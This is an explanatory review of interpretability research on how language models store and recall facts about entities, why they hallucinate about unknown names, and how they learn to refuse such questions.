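# How language models represent what they know about an entity and learn to refuse questions about entities they do not know

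## Known entities, unknown entities and the refusal to answer

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people ask these assistants for facts about athletes, films and cities. Unless the assistant runs a search, its reply comes from what the model learned in training. The model can reply in the same confident tone when it never learned the answer.

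A language model asked "When was the player LeBron James born?" may recall a date it learned, make one up, or reply that it has no such information. Ideally, it recalls the date for James but refuses to answer when his name is replaced with an invented one, such as Wilson Brown. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) used both names in a study of Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The model declined to answer the question about Brown, but it invented an answer after the researchers altered one aspect of its internal state.

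In this example, James is the entity, date of birth is the relation, and 30 December 1984 is the attribute. Here, a hallucination is an attribute that the model invents and states confidently when it cannot answer the question from what it learned. Other authors use the word more loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five years of papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest did not distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of uncertainty, which is the distinction that matters for refusal.

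### What happens inside the model

A model processes text as tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word or part of one, and names often span several. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of the Polish Bielik models, Brzezinka (2026) counted two to eight tokens per athlete's name with one method of splitting text and four to eleven with another.

The model holds a vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. The vector has 1,536 numbers in the smallest Bielik model and 4,096 in the largest. It initially encodes only the token, then passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model). Each layer computes a result from the vectors it receives and adds it back to them. This running sum is called the residual stream.

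Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "James" can reflect that "LeBron" came before it. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the top layer, the vector at the last position is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

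Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name. Researchers therefore usually look for a model's information about an entity at this token, called the entity token.

Researchers mostly look for a direction in the model's internal vectors. A vector of 1,536 numbers is a point in a 1,536-dimensional space, just as a vector of two numbers is a point on a plane. A direction d is an arrow of length one in that space, and the position of a vector x along it is the dot product x · d. If this number tracks some property, such as whether a name is familiar, then the model represents the property linearly. One can find such a direction with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to be high for vectors from one group of inputs and low for vectors from another. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability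 that the probe ranks a random member of the first group above a random member of the second; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present, but it is much harder to determine whether the model uses it.

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

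x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and the a's are activations, nearly all zero for any given x. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of non-zero activations. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and people work out what it responds to once training is done. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that are active at the entity token almost only when the model can recall facts about the entity, and others that are active almost only when it cannot.

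Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

Suppose the residual stream had just two dimensions, with x = (2, 1) at the entity token and d = (0.6, 0.8). The position of x along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 adds 5d = (3, 4) to x, which gives x_new = (5, 5) and moves the position along d to 3 + 4 = 7. The position along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to d, stays at −1. Suppose also that ordinary prompts only give positions along d between −1 and 4, which is the direction's natural range. The steered position of 7 lies well outside that range, so the model continues from a state that ordinary prompts do not produce. These proportions are realistic, since Ferrando and colleagues steered with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vectors they were adding to, and here α is a little over twice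 the length of x.

### Why a base model guesses and a chat model sometimes declines

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They start by pretraining a model on a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces an instruction-tuned model.

Pretraining gives a base model little reason to produce "I don't know" because, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out, it always requires a guess at the next word. A text that begins "Wilson Brown was born on" almost always continues with a date, and pretraining rewards the model for the probability it gave to the words that did follow. A model that doesn't know the date does best to spread its probability over the possible dates. If it moved half of that probability to "I don't know", it would halve the probability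 of the true date, and its loss would rise by one bit each time a date followed.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They begin from the awkward fact that some models never err: one that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is useless as a model of text. For models that do fit the text well, they connect generating statements with judging them. Take a base model and use it as a judge, so that a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Test this judge on a mixture, half true statements and half random false ones. Then

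error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which should be small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. And a birthday follows no pattern, so for people whose birthdays the model never learned the judge can do little better than toss a coin. A related bound makes the size of the problem concrete: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. None of this needs errors in the training text.

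So models have to learn to refuse in later training. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucination. The results are partial at best. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B two sets of 400 questions about unknown entities, and it abstained on 33% of one set and 37% of the other. Brzezinka found only two refusals in 2,520 answers about athletes from the Bielik models, which are also instruction-tuned, although two thirds of those answers concerned obscure or invented athletes. Explicitly inviting a model to abstain does not always help either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

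A model gives a knowledge refusal, which some papers call knowledge abstention, when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Chat models also decline requests that they could fulfil but that their developers consider harmful, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. Both kinds of refusal may open with the same apology, so a researcher who counts apologies can easily mix them up. Declining a question that the model could have answered correctly is called an over-refusal, and it is a side effect of training a model to be more cautious.

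The number of knowledge refusals measured depends on how they are counted. Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Che and Li had another language model sort each reply into one of six categories. Four of these count as abstention: an explicit refusal, a statement of uncertainty, a claim of inability, and a reply that the entity does not exist or the question rests on a false premise. A reply that hedges and then gives an answer counts as an answer. On ordinary output the two methods give almost the same total, 130 and 132 abstentions in 400 replies. On output from the steered model, phrase matching gives 369 abstentions and the six-way sorting 316, presumably because steering produces more replies that contain both an apology and an answer. Part of a published steering effect may therefore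 come from the counting method, though in this case most of the effect remains under the six-way sorting.

### Recognising a name, knowing the fact, answering correctly

"The model knows LeBron James" can mean that the model recognizes the name, that it has learned the attribute being asked about, or that its next answer will be right. Any of these can be true without the others, and much confusion about hallucination comes from treating a signal for one as a signal for another.

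Language models often represent an entity as familiar but can't reliably state facts about it. Brzezinka prompted four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to say in one sentence who or what an entity is. The entities were athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and each group had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. But when Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete, all five were correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. This count is strict, since the judge also failed some answers only because the length limit had cut them off.

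or four, or all five, as the pass mark, forgave omissions of that sort, and the reported count rose to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The typical error was to get the person right and add an achievement that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

An entity's fame helps models learn some facts about it far more than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares questions about names with questions about founding years and finds that the gap between them widens as entities become more prominent. It explains that the training text must mention each fact often enough, and that the entity's fame alone is not sufficient. Questions about founding years drew wrong answers in 37–47% of cases, compared with under 1% for capitals. Models can also wrongly treat a name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and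 GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names.

Models can also fail to state a fact they have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models and trained a linear classifier on the models' internal vectors to score the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is a generous standard for knowledge, because the correct answer had to be supplied before the classifier could pick it out. But there is also behavioural evidence from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models and found that letting a model reason before it answers recovers 40–65% of the facts that it has encoded but cannot state directly.

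A familiarity detector may therefore miss a wrong birth date for LeBron James even if it flags Wilson Brown as unfamiliar. When Brzezinka's probe was tested on separating correct answers from hallucinated ones about famous athletes, the results were erratic. Its best AUROC was 0.93, but in another case it scored below the shuffled-label baseline.

### How studies decide what a model knows

Researchers have to test a model to find out which entities it knows. Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the base model complete sentences about their attributes. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are specific to the model tested, so a film that is unknown to Gemma 2 2B may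 be known to a larger model in the same family.

The researchers concede that these labels can be wrong in both directions. A model may pass as knowing an entity by guessing at least two attributes correctly. They asked about three attributes for players (birthplace, birthdate and teams) and six for films, including genre and duration. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing each attribute, independently of the others, it would pass for about 3% of the players it had never met and 11% of the films. These percentages are only illustrative, but asking about more attributes does make it easier to get two right by luck. A model may also know a good deal about a player and still miss the three attributes on the list. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) avoids a fixed list by asking an open question, "Tell me what you know about" the person, and gives credit only for a true, specific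 fact that nobody could guess from the prompt.

Wording also affects whether a model answers correctly. Che and Li asked the same questions about 500 entities under a common name and a rare alias, such as the genre of the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and of "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common name. Kim and colleagues classify an error as a semantic illusion if some rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer, and as a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses uncertainty. Further rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a count of what a model does not know is an upper bound. In their tests, the labels stabilized at about ten paraphrases.

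Studies use different cut-offs for what counts as known. *BARREL* (2025), a method for training models to admit ignorance, treats a question as known if at least one of many sampled answers is right, even if that answer was a lucky guess. It labels questions rather than entities. Percentages from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

Ferrando and colleagues excluded entities that fall between known and unknown, such as a film about which the model gets exactly one attribute right, so their data test a detector only on clear cases. Such entities come up often in ordinary use, where the model can easily recognize a name but lack the fact a user asks for.

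## How a model recalls an attribute of an entity

To answer "Who directed 12 Angry Men?" with "Sidney Lumet", a model has to combine the film with the relation "directed by" somewhere in its layers. Researchers mostly study this by having the model complete a sentence such as "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", because the next token then begins the answer. The model computes that token at the last position, "by". Information it has learned about the film accumulates at an earlier position, the entity token "Men".

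In the usual account of how a model completes "12 Angry Men was directed by", attention heads in the first layers copy information about "12" and "Angry" to the position of "Men". MLPs in the next layers then add facts about the film there, such as its director, year and cast, whether or not they are needed to complete the sentence. Other heads copy the relation from "directed" to the last position, "by". Finally, heads in later layers copy the director from "Men" to "by". Most of the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

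### Activation patching

Much of this account relies on activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their version causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

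1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save the vector at every position and layer and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the name's tokens. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one vector, at one position and one layer, with its saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

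Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% after one vector is restored. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and restoring that vector recovers 25 of them. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer shows where the information passes.

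Meng and colleagues made this map for GPT-2 XL, averaging over 1,000 facts. The total effect was 18.6 points, and restoring one vector at the entity token in layer 15 recovered 8.7. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they froze the MLPs at the entity token in their corrupted state, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those vectors matter only because later MLPs process them.

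Noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text would not produce. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this by using a different name as the corruption: they took vectors from a prompt about a known entity and inserted them into a prompt about an unknown one. They measured the outcome in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the known player's team is the Lakers and the model answers "Warriors" for the unknown player, the measure is

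recovered share = [logit(Lakers) − logit(Warriors), patched run] ÷ [logit(Lakers) − logit(Warriors), clean run]

A value of 1 means that the patched vector brought back the whole preference for the Lakers.

Patching shows that information passes through a vector, but it doesn't show that the nearby weights store the fact. To support that stronger claim, Meng and colleagues edited a single MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. However, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing layers other than those identified by causal tracing can also change a fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. A summary of this dispute on Bau Lab's *Factual Association* page concludes that many parameters and layers take part in retrieving a fact.

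### From the name to facts about the entity

In 2023 Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the first half of the process for one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of a name at its last token. For a two-token name like "Michael Jordan", the result is roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan". The athlete's sport is hard to read from this sum because many people share each name. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the sum into a vector from which a linear probe reads the correct sport about 90% of the time.

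The team then removed parts of the model to find out which were necessary for the task. They deleted all the text before the name, switched off attention from layer 2 onwards, and replaced the later layers with a fixed linear readout. Accuracy was still 85% when they stopped at layer 6 and reached 94% with more MLP layers. So the model looks up the sport when it reaches the name, even without any earlier clue about sport. It presumably looks up the director of *12 Angry Men* in the same way.

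It is much less clear how the MLPs store such a lookup table. Nothing in the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so the model has to memorise each case, and the team found no simple scheme in individual neurons or layers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the standard account with an idealised "Michael Jordan" feature whose outgoing weights encode the facts about him, but real models are messier. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe how to build chosen facts into an MLP, but they say it is still unclear how language models store facts.

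In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined a wider range of facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model. They took the vector at the entity token and applied the step that normally turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. This way of reading vectors is approximate, especially in early layers, but its results agree with those from patching.

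### From the facts to the answer

Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to selected tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the entity. They saw the same order in prompts that put the relation before the name, such as "Who directed 12 Angry Men?"

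The later heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent at the entity token. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens suggested by the vector at the entity token, but first in the attention layer's output. Extraction became up to 50% less frequent when the researchers replaced the enriched vectors with versions from early layers. In GPT-2, attention put the answer first in at least one layer for only 68% of the prompts, so extraction by attention does not account for about a third of correct answers. MLPs at the last position did so for 31% of the prompts, including some where attention did too.

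*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that several parts of the model each add to the correct answer. This is a cruder mechanism than the one this account suggests, in which the relation works like a query that selects one fact. The residual stream is a running sum, so one can calculate how much each head adds directly to the logit of each possible answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads in Pythia 2.8B read from the entity and raise "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from the relation and raise "Italy", "Spain" and other countries, and a third group does both. MLPs also raise many countries. Most of these contributions would not be enough alone, but they all raise "Italy".

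In an example with invented numbers, heads that read from *12 Angry Men* add 3 to the logits of "Lumet", "Fonda" (its star) and "1957". Heads that read from "directed by" add 3 to "Lumet", "Hitchcock" and "Kubrick". "Lumet" ends up with 6 and each of the others with 3. A lead of 3 in logits makes a token e³, or about 20, times as probable, so the model answers "Lumet", even though each group of heads raised two other tokens by the same amount.

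Heads that read from the entity often retrieve facts about it that are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one such head raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Heads that read from the relation raise the scores of much the same answers whatever the entity is. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. Their preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the entity in larger models.

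Ferrando and colleagues repeated the patching analysis in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found a similar circuit for players, films, songs and cities. In the 2B model, two attribute-extraction heads matter for all four types: L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes two of his teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote "Jamaican" and "reggae". The heads also promote some odd tokens, such as "Volkswagen" for the German town of Detmold.

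Both heads attend much more to the entity token when the entity is known. Similarly, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2024) had earlier linked attention to the entity's tokens with accurate answers. The difference in attention could be a cause of successful recall or only a sign of it, although Ferrando and colleagues also changed this attention by steering along their recognition directions.

### How the model keeps entities apart

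To recall the right facts, a model must work out which entity a name refers to. "Georgia" may be a country or an American state, and one entity can have several names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B separate entities internally. They collected vectors at the last token of many mentions and checked whether vectors for the same entity lay close together. They measured the share of vectors in an entity's cluster that belong to that entity, which resembles precision, and the share of the entity's mentions that fall inside its cluster, which resembles recall.

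The combined scores were about 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 for entities with varying names. In Llama 2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the representations of the two Georgias had separated. Scores were lower when an entity's names had little spelling in common. The same model scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

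Entities were easiest to separate about a fifth of the way through the layers, where a linear probe also scored around 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, 20 dimensions were enough for a score of 0.90, 3% below the score with all 4,096. The researchers chose those dimensions using the entity labels, so the result shows that a small linear subspace separates the entities, but the model may not use that subspace. They gave the models each sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy, because the vectors for a name in the first copy can't reflect the words after it. Separation may be worse when a sentence appears only once, as it does in ordinary text.

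Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) measured how much of an entity's name can be recovered from a single vector. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, they took the vector at the entity token and fed it back into the model as if it were an input token, followed by a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. The best models in the Pythia and Phi families reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2, the best model tested on arbitrary three-token sequences, reproduced only 9% of them, so the vector at the entity token holds far more about a name than about ordinary preceding text.

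Whether the vector contained the full name depended more on how often the name occurred in a large training corpus than on its length in tokens. For rare names, it often did not. When the model also had access to the original text, it reproduced 93% of names, because it could copy them from there. A model can therefore handle a name well without having stored it as a unit.

This method, which they call the Entity Lens, can be applied at any position in a text. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it recovers "Paris" from Phi-2's vectors for the nickname and "Eiffel Tower" from the vector at "landmark". Morand and colleagues also used 50 examples to fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the vector of a landmark to the vector of its country, and obtained the exact country name for 74% of new landmarks. Averaging the vectors of all tokens in a name made the name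 easier to recover but the country harder, which fits the view that facts about an entity gather at its last token.

### Whether other models work the same way

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* Most GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern, in which early MLPs at the entity token contribute most to recall. In models based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and the researchers concluded that these models store many of their facts in attention layers.

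Their own tests give conflicting results on this point. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping the attention layer with the most concentrated effect corrupted while restoring the rest reduced the recovery by only 8%. Doing the same to an MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They argue that information can flow around a blocked attention layer, so they also ran a stronger test that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Zeroing early attention this way did considerable damage in Qwen. But early attention also combines the parts of a name, and without it the MLPs may have only the last piece to look up, so the damage could occur even if the facts are stored in the MLPs. Results also varied within the Llama family. In the same test, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention, while Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLPs.

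Information about the relation is also more spread out than a simple circuit diagram suggests, and much of it comes from words other than the entity. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the position just before the answer. The probes were right about 90% of the time when given the separate contributions of many attention heads. Accuracy fell to about 65% when they were given only what the heads had fetched from the entity token, compared with 20% for guessing. Popovič and Färber note that their analysis explains the probe's decisions, not the model's own computation.

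Theoretical work suggests that models might differ in part because the transformer design allows more than one way to recall an attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) starts with entity vectors that already contain all the attributes and proves that a transformer can select the requested one in at least two ways. Attention can mix the entity with the relation and leave the selection to an MLP, or a set of heads, one per relation, can select the attribute without an MLP. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction closer to what Chughtai and colleagues observed, in which one head raises every attribute of the requested type and another filters out those that do not belong to the entity. Both papers' constructions are for simplified models.

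### When the name is unfamiliar

Ferrando and colleagues used "20 Angry Men" as an example of an unknown film. Early attention can gather this name as easily as the real title, because this requires no knowledge of the film. The MLPs have no stored facts about the film to add. But an invented name made of familiar parts could still pick up associations that belong to other entities, because single tokens already carry some associations. Geva and colleagues found that even before the first layer, 19% of the top 50 tokens for a name's most informative token were plausible attributes of the entity in GPT-2, and 29% were in GPT-J.

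The relation reaches the last position as usual, and the heads that read from it still raise the scores of directors' names. In the numerical example, removing the film's contribution leaves "Lumet", "Hitchcock" and "Kubrick" tied at 3. A base model would then pick one of them and produce a fluent, plausible but invented answer. This is an inference from the additive account, and the main circuit studies did not test it. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts the model answered correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only those where the correct answer was among the top ten tokens. Ferrando and colleagues made the clearest direct comparison and found that the extraction heads attend less to the entity token when the name is unknown.

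Recall can also fail for a familiar entity. Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that models invent answers either because early MLPs add too little information about the entity or because later layers fail to extract the right attribute. The second cause could explain some of the cases Gekhman and colleagues found, in which a model ranked the correct answer highest internally but never produced it. A model may also fail to connect a name with the entity it knows, as with "Taugrés", which may be why Che and Li measured lower accuracy for rare aliases.

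The first of Yu's two causes can affect one attribute of an entity but not others. A model may have learned who starred in a film but not who directed it. The entity token then carries facts about the film, and the extraction heads may attend to it strongly, but it contains no director for them to extract. The heads that read from "directed by" still supply several candidate directors.

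## Linear relations and invented answers

Once the entity token carries facts about a film, the upper layers still have to turn that vector into a director's name. They use many attention heads and MLPs, whose combined effect is far from linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for some relations all this computation comes close to one multiplication and one addition:

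o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector at the entity token in a lower or middle layer, and o is the vector at the last position after the top layer, which the model converts into next-token probabilities. The letters stand for subject and object, as the entity and the attribute are usually called in this literature. W is a matrix and b is a constant vector, and each relation has its own W and b. A function of this form is called an affine map.

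The proposal worked for about half of the 47 relations they tested. So the model represents only some of an entity's attributes linearly, even among those it states correctly.

The affine map o = Ws + b gives every possible answer its own direction in the space of s. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model scores a token by taking the dot product of o with that token's output vector u. This equals (Wᵀu) · s plus a constant, so the score of "Paris" depends only on the position of s along the direction Wᵀu.

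### Estimating and testing the map

Hernandez and colleagues did not train W on correct answers. They derived it from the model itself. If the wording of the prompt is fixed, the layers above s compute some function F, with o = F(s). Close to one entity's vector s₀, a straight-line approximation holds:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives how fast each number in o changes as each number in s changes. The right-hand side expands to Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀], so W is J and b is the term in brackets. They computed W and b for eight entities, each in a prompt with the other seven as worked examples, and averaged the results. The averaged slopes were too small, so they also multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

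This example uses invented numbers, vectors of length two and no extra constant. The relation is the sport an athlete plays. The output vector is (1, 0) for "basketball" and (0, 1) for "baseball".

1. For LeBron James, s = (2, 0) and F(s) = (6, 1). The slopes are 2.5 for the first number and 1 for the second, so Js = (5, 0) and b = (6, 1) − (5, 0) = (1, 1).
2. For Babe Ruth, s = (0, 2) and F(s) = (1, 3). The slopes are 1.5 and 1, so Js = (0, 2) and b is again (1, 1).
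3. On average, W doubles the first number and keeps the second, and b = (1, 1).
4. For a new player, Tim Duncan, s = (1.5, 0.5). The map gives (3, 0.5) + (1, 1) = (4, 1.5), so "basketball" scores 4 and "baseball" 1.5.

The map passes its first test if the full model also answers "basketball" for Duncan. Faithfulness is the share of new entities for which the two answers match, whether or not the model is right.

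The second test, causality, runs the map backwards. To change Duncan's sport to baseball, we take the difference between Ruth's output and Duncan's, (1, 3) − (4, 1.5) = (−3, 1.5). We then undo W by halving the first number, which gives (−1.5, 1.5). Adding this to Duncan's vector gives (0, 2), which is Ruth's vector. The researchers run the model from the edited vector and check whether it answers "baseball". In a real model the exact inverse of W amplifies noise, so they use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest components.

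### Which relations fit

The table gives results for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Hernandez and colleagues used only entities for which GPT-J gave the correct attribute, so a low score does not mean the model lacked the facts.

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
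| Person → university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person → father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company → chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Grammatical relations scored even higher than capitals, with 98% faithfulness for comparatives such as "big" → "bigger". The relations with the lowest faithfulness mostly have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer can't encode such a large set of answers linearly, so the model uses a more complicated procedure spread over several layers.

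The map extracts facts that the early layers added. When the researchers applied it to the entity's vector from before the first layer, faithfulness dropped sharply. It also dropped when they added a constant vector instead of multiplying by W.

Both tests score only the first token of the answer, which inflates the results for some relations. The 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens, because so many names begin with "University". Morand and colleagues avoided this problem in their map from landmarks to countries by requiring the full country name.

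An affine map can also recover a fact that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and asked GPT-J to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the correct answer first in 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the entity, the correct answer ranked first in 54%.

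### Why some relations are linear and others are not

One factor is how often the training text mentions the entity and its attribute together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for about 25 relations and found a correlation of 0.82 with causality in the OLMo models, whose training data are public. Average causality exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It did not matter when in pretraining this happened. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times. Given worked examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. A model can therefore learn rare facts well without storing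 them linearly.

Linearity may also depend less on the relation than on what the entity's vector already contains. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "{} is known for" to estimate which words an entity's vector makes the model likely to produce. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answer to a specific question. A country's capital ranks high, for example, but a person's father rarely does. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, the ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although it used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

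The maps are also less specific than the relations they are named after. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. A map fitted to the stereotypical gender of occupations worked better on character traits than the map fitted to those traits. They concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular facts.

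If a model gives the same answer for every entity, the relation is trivially linear, because W = 0 and a suitable b fit it perfectly. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, therefore introduced a score that flags relations with nearly constant answers. They also found that linearity differs between models. For example, a linear readout of a sentence's tense matched Llama 3.1 8B closely but Gemma 2 2B much less well. Most of the properties they studied belong to sentences, so the results provide little direct evidence about entities. *All or None* (2024) formally defines relational linearity. According to Rohweder and colleagues, its main result is that, under suitable conditions, the property holds either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

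### How a linear map could produce an invented answer

An affine map returns an output for any vector, including that of an entity that does not exist. Suppose Wilson Brown, the invented player, has s = (0.2, 0.3) in the example above. The map gives (0.4, 0.3) + (1, 1) = (1.4, 1.3), so "basketball" wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Most of each score comes from b, which is the same for everyone. A word with the output vector (−1, 0), such as "Paris", would score −1.4. So b ensures that the answer is a sport, and the name's slight associations determine which one.

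Rohweder and colleagues found a similar split between the constant and the entity term in real maps. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant from the map for "capital" with the entity term from the map for "largest city". The combination gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original "capital" map. The constant therefore mostly determines what kind of answer the map produces.

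Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, proposed that linear relations are a source of hallucination. If a relation is linear, the model can easily produce a plausible attribute for an unknown entity, which makes the gap in its knowledge harder to detect. If a relation is not linear, recall depends more on information about the particular entity. The model has no such information about an unknown entity, so it cannot easily produce an answer and is more likely to refuse.

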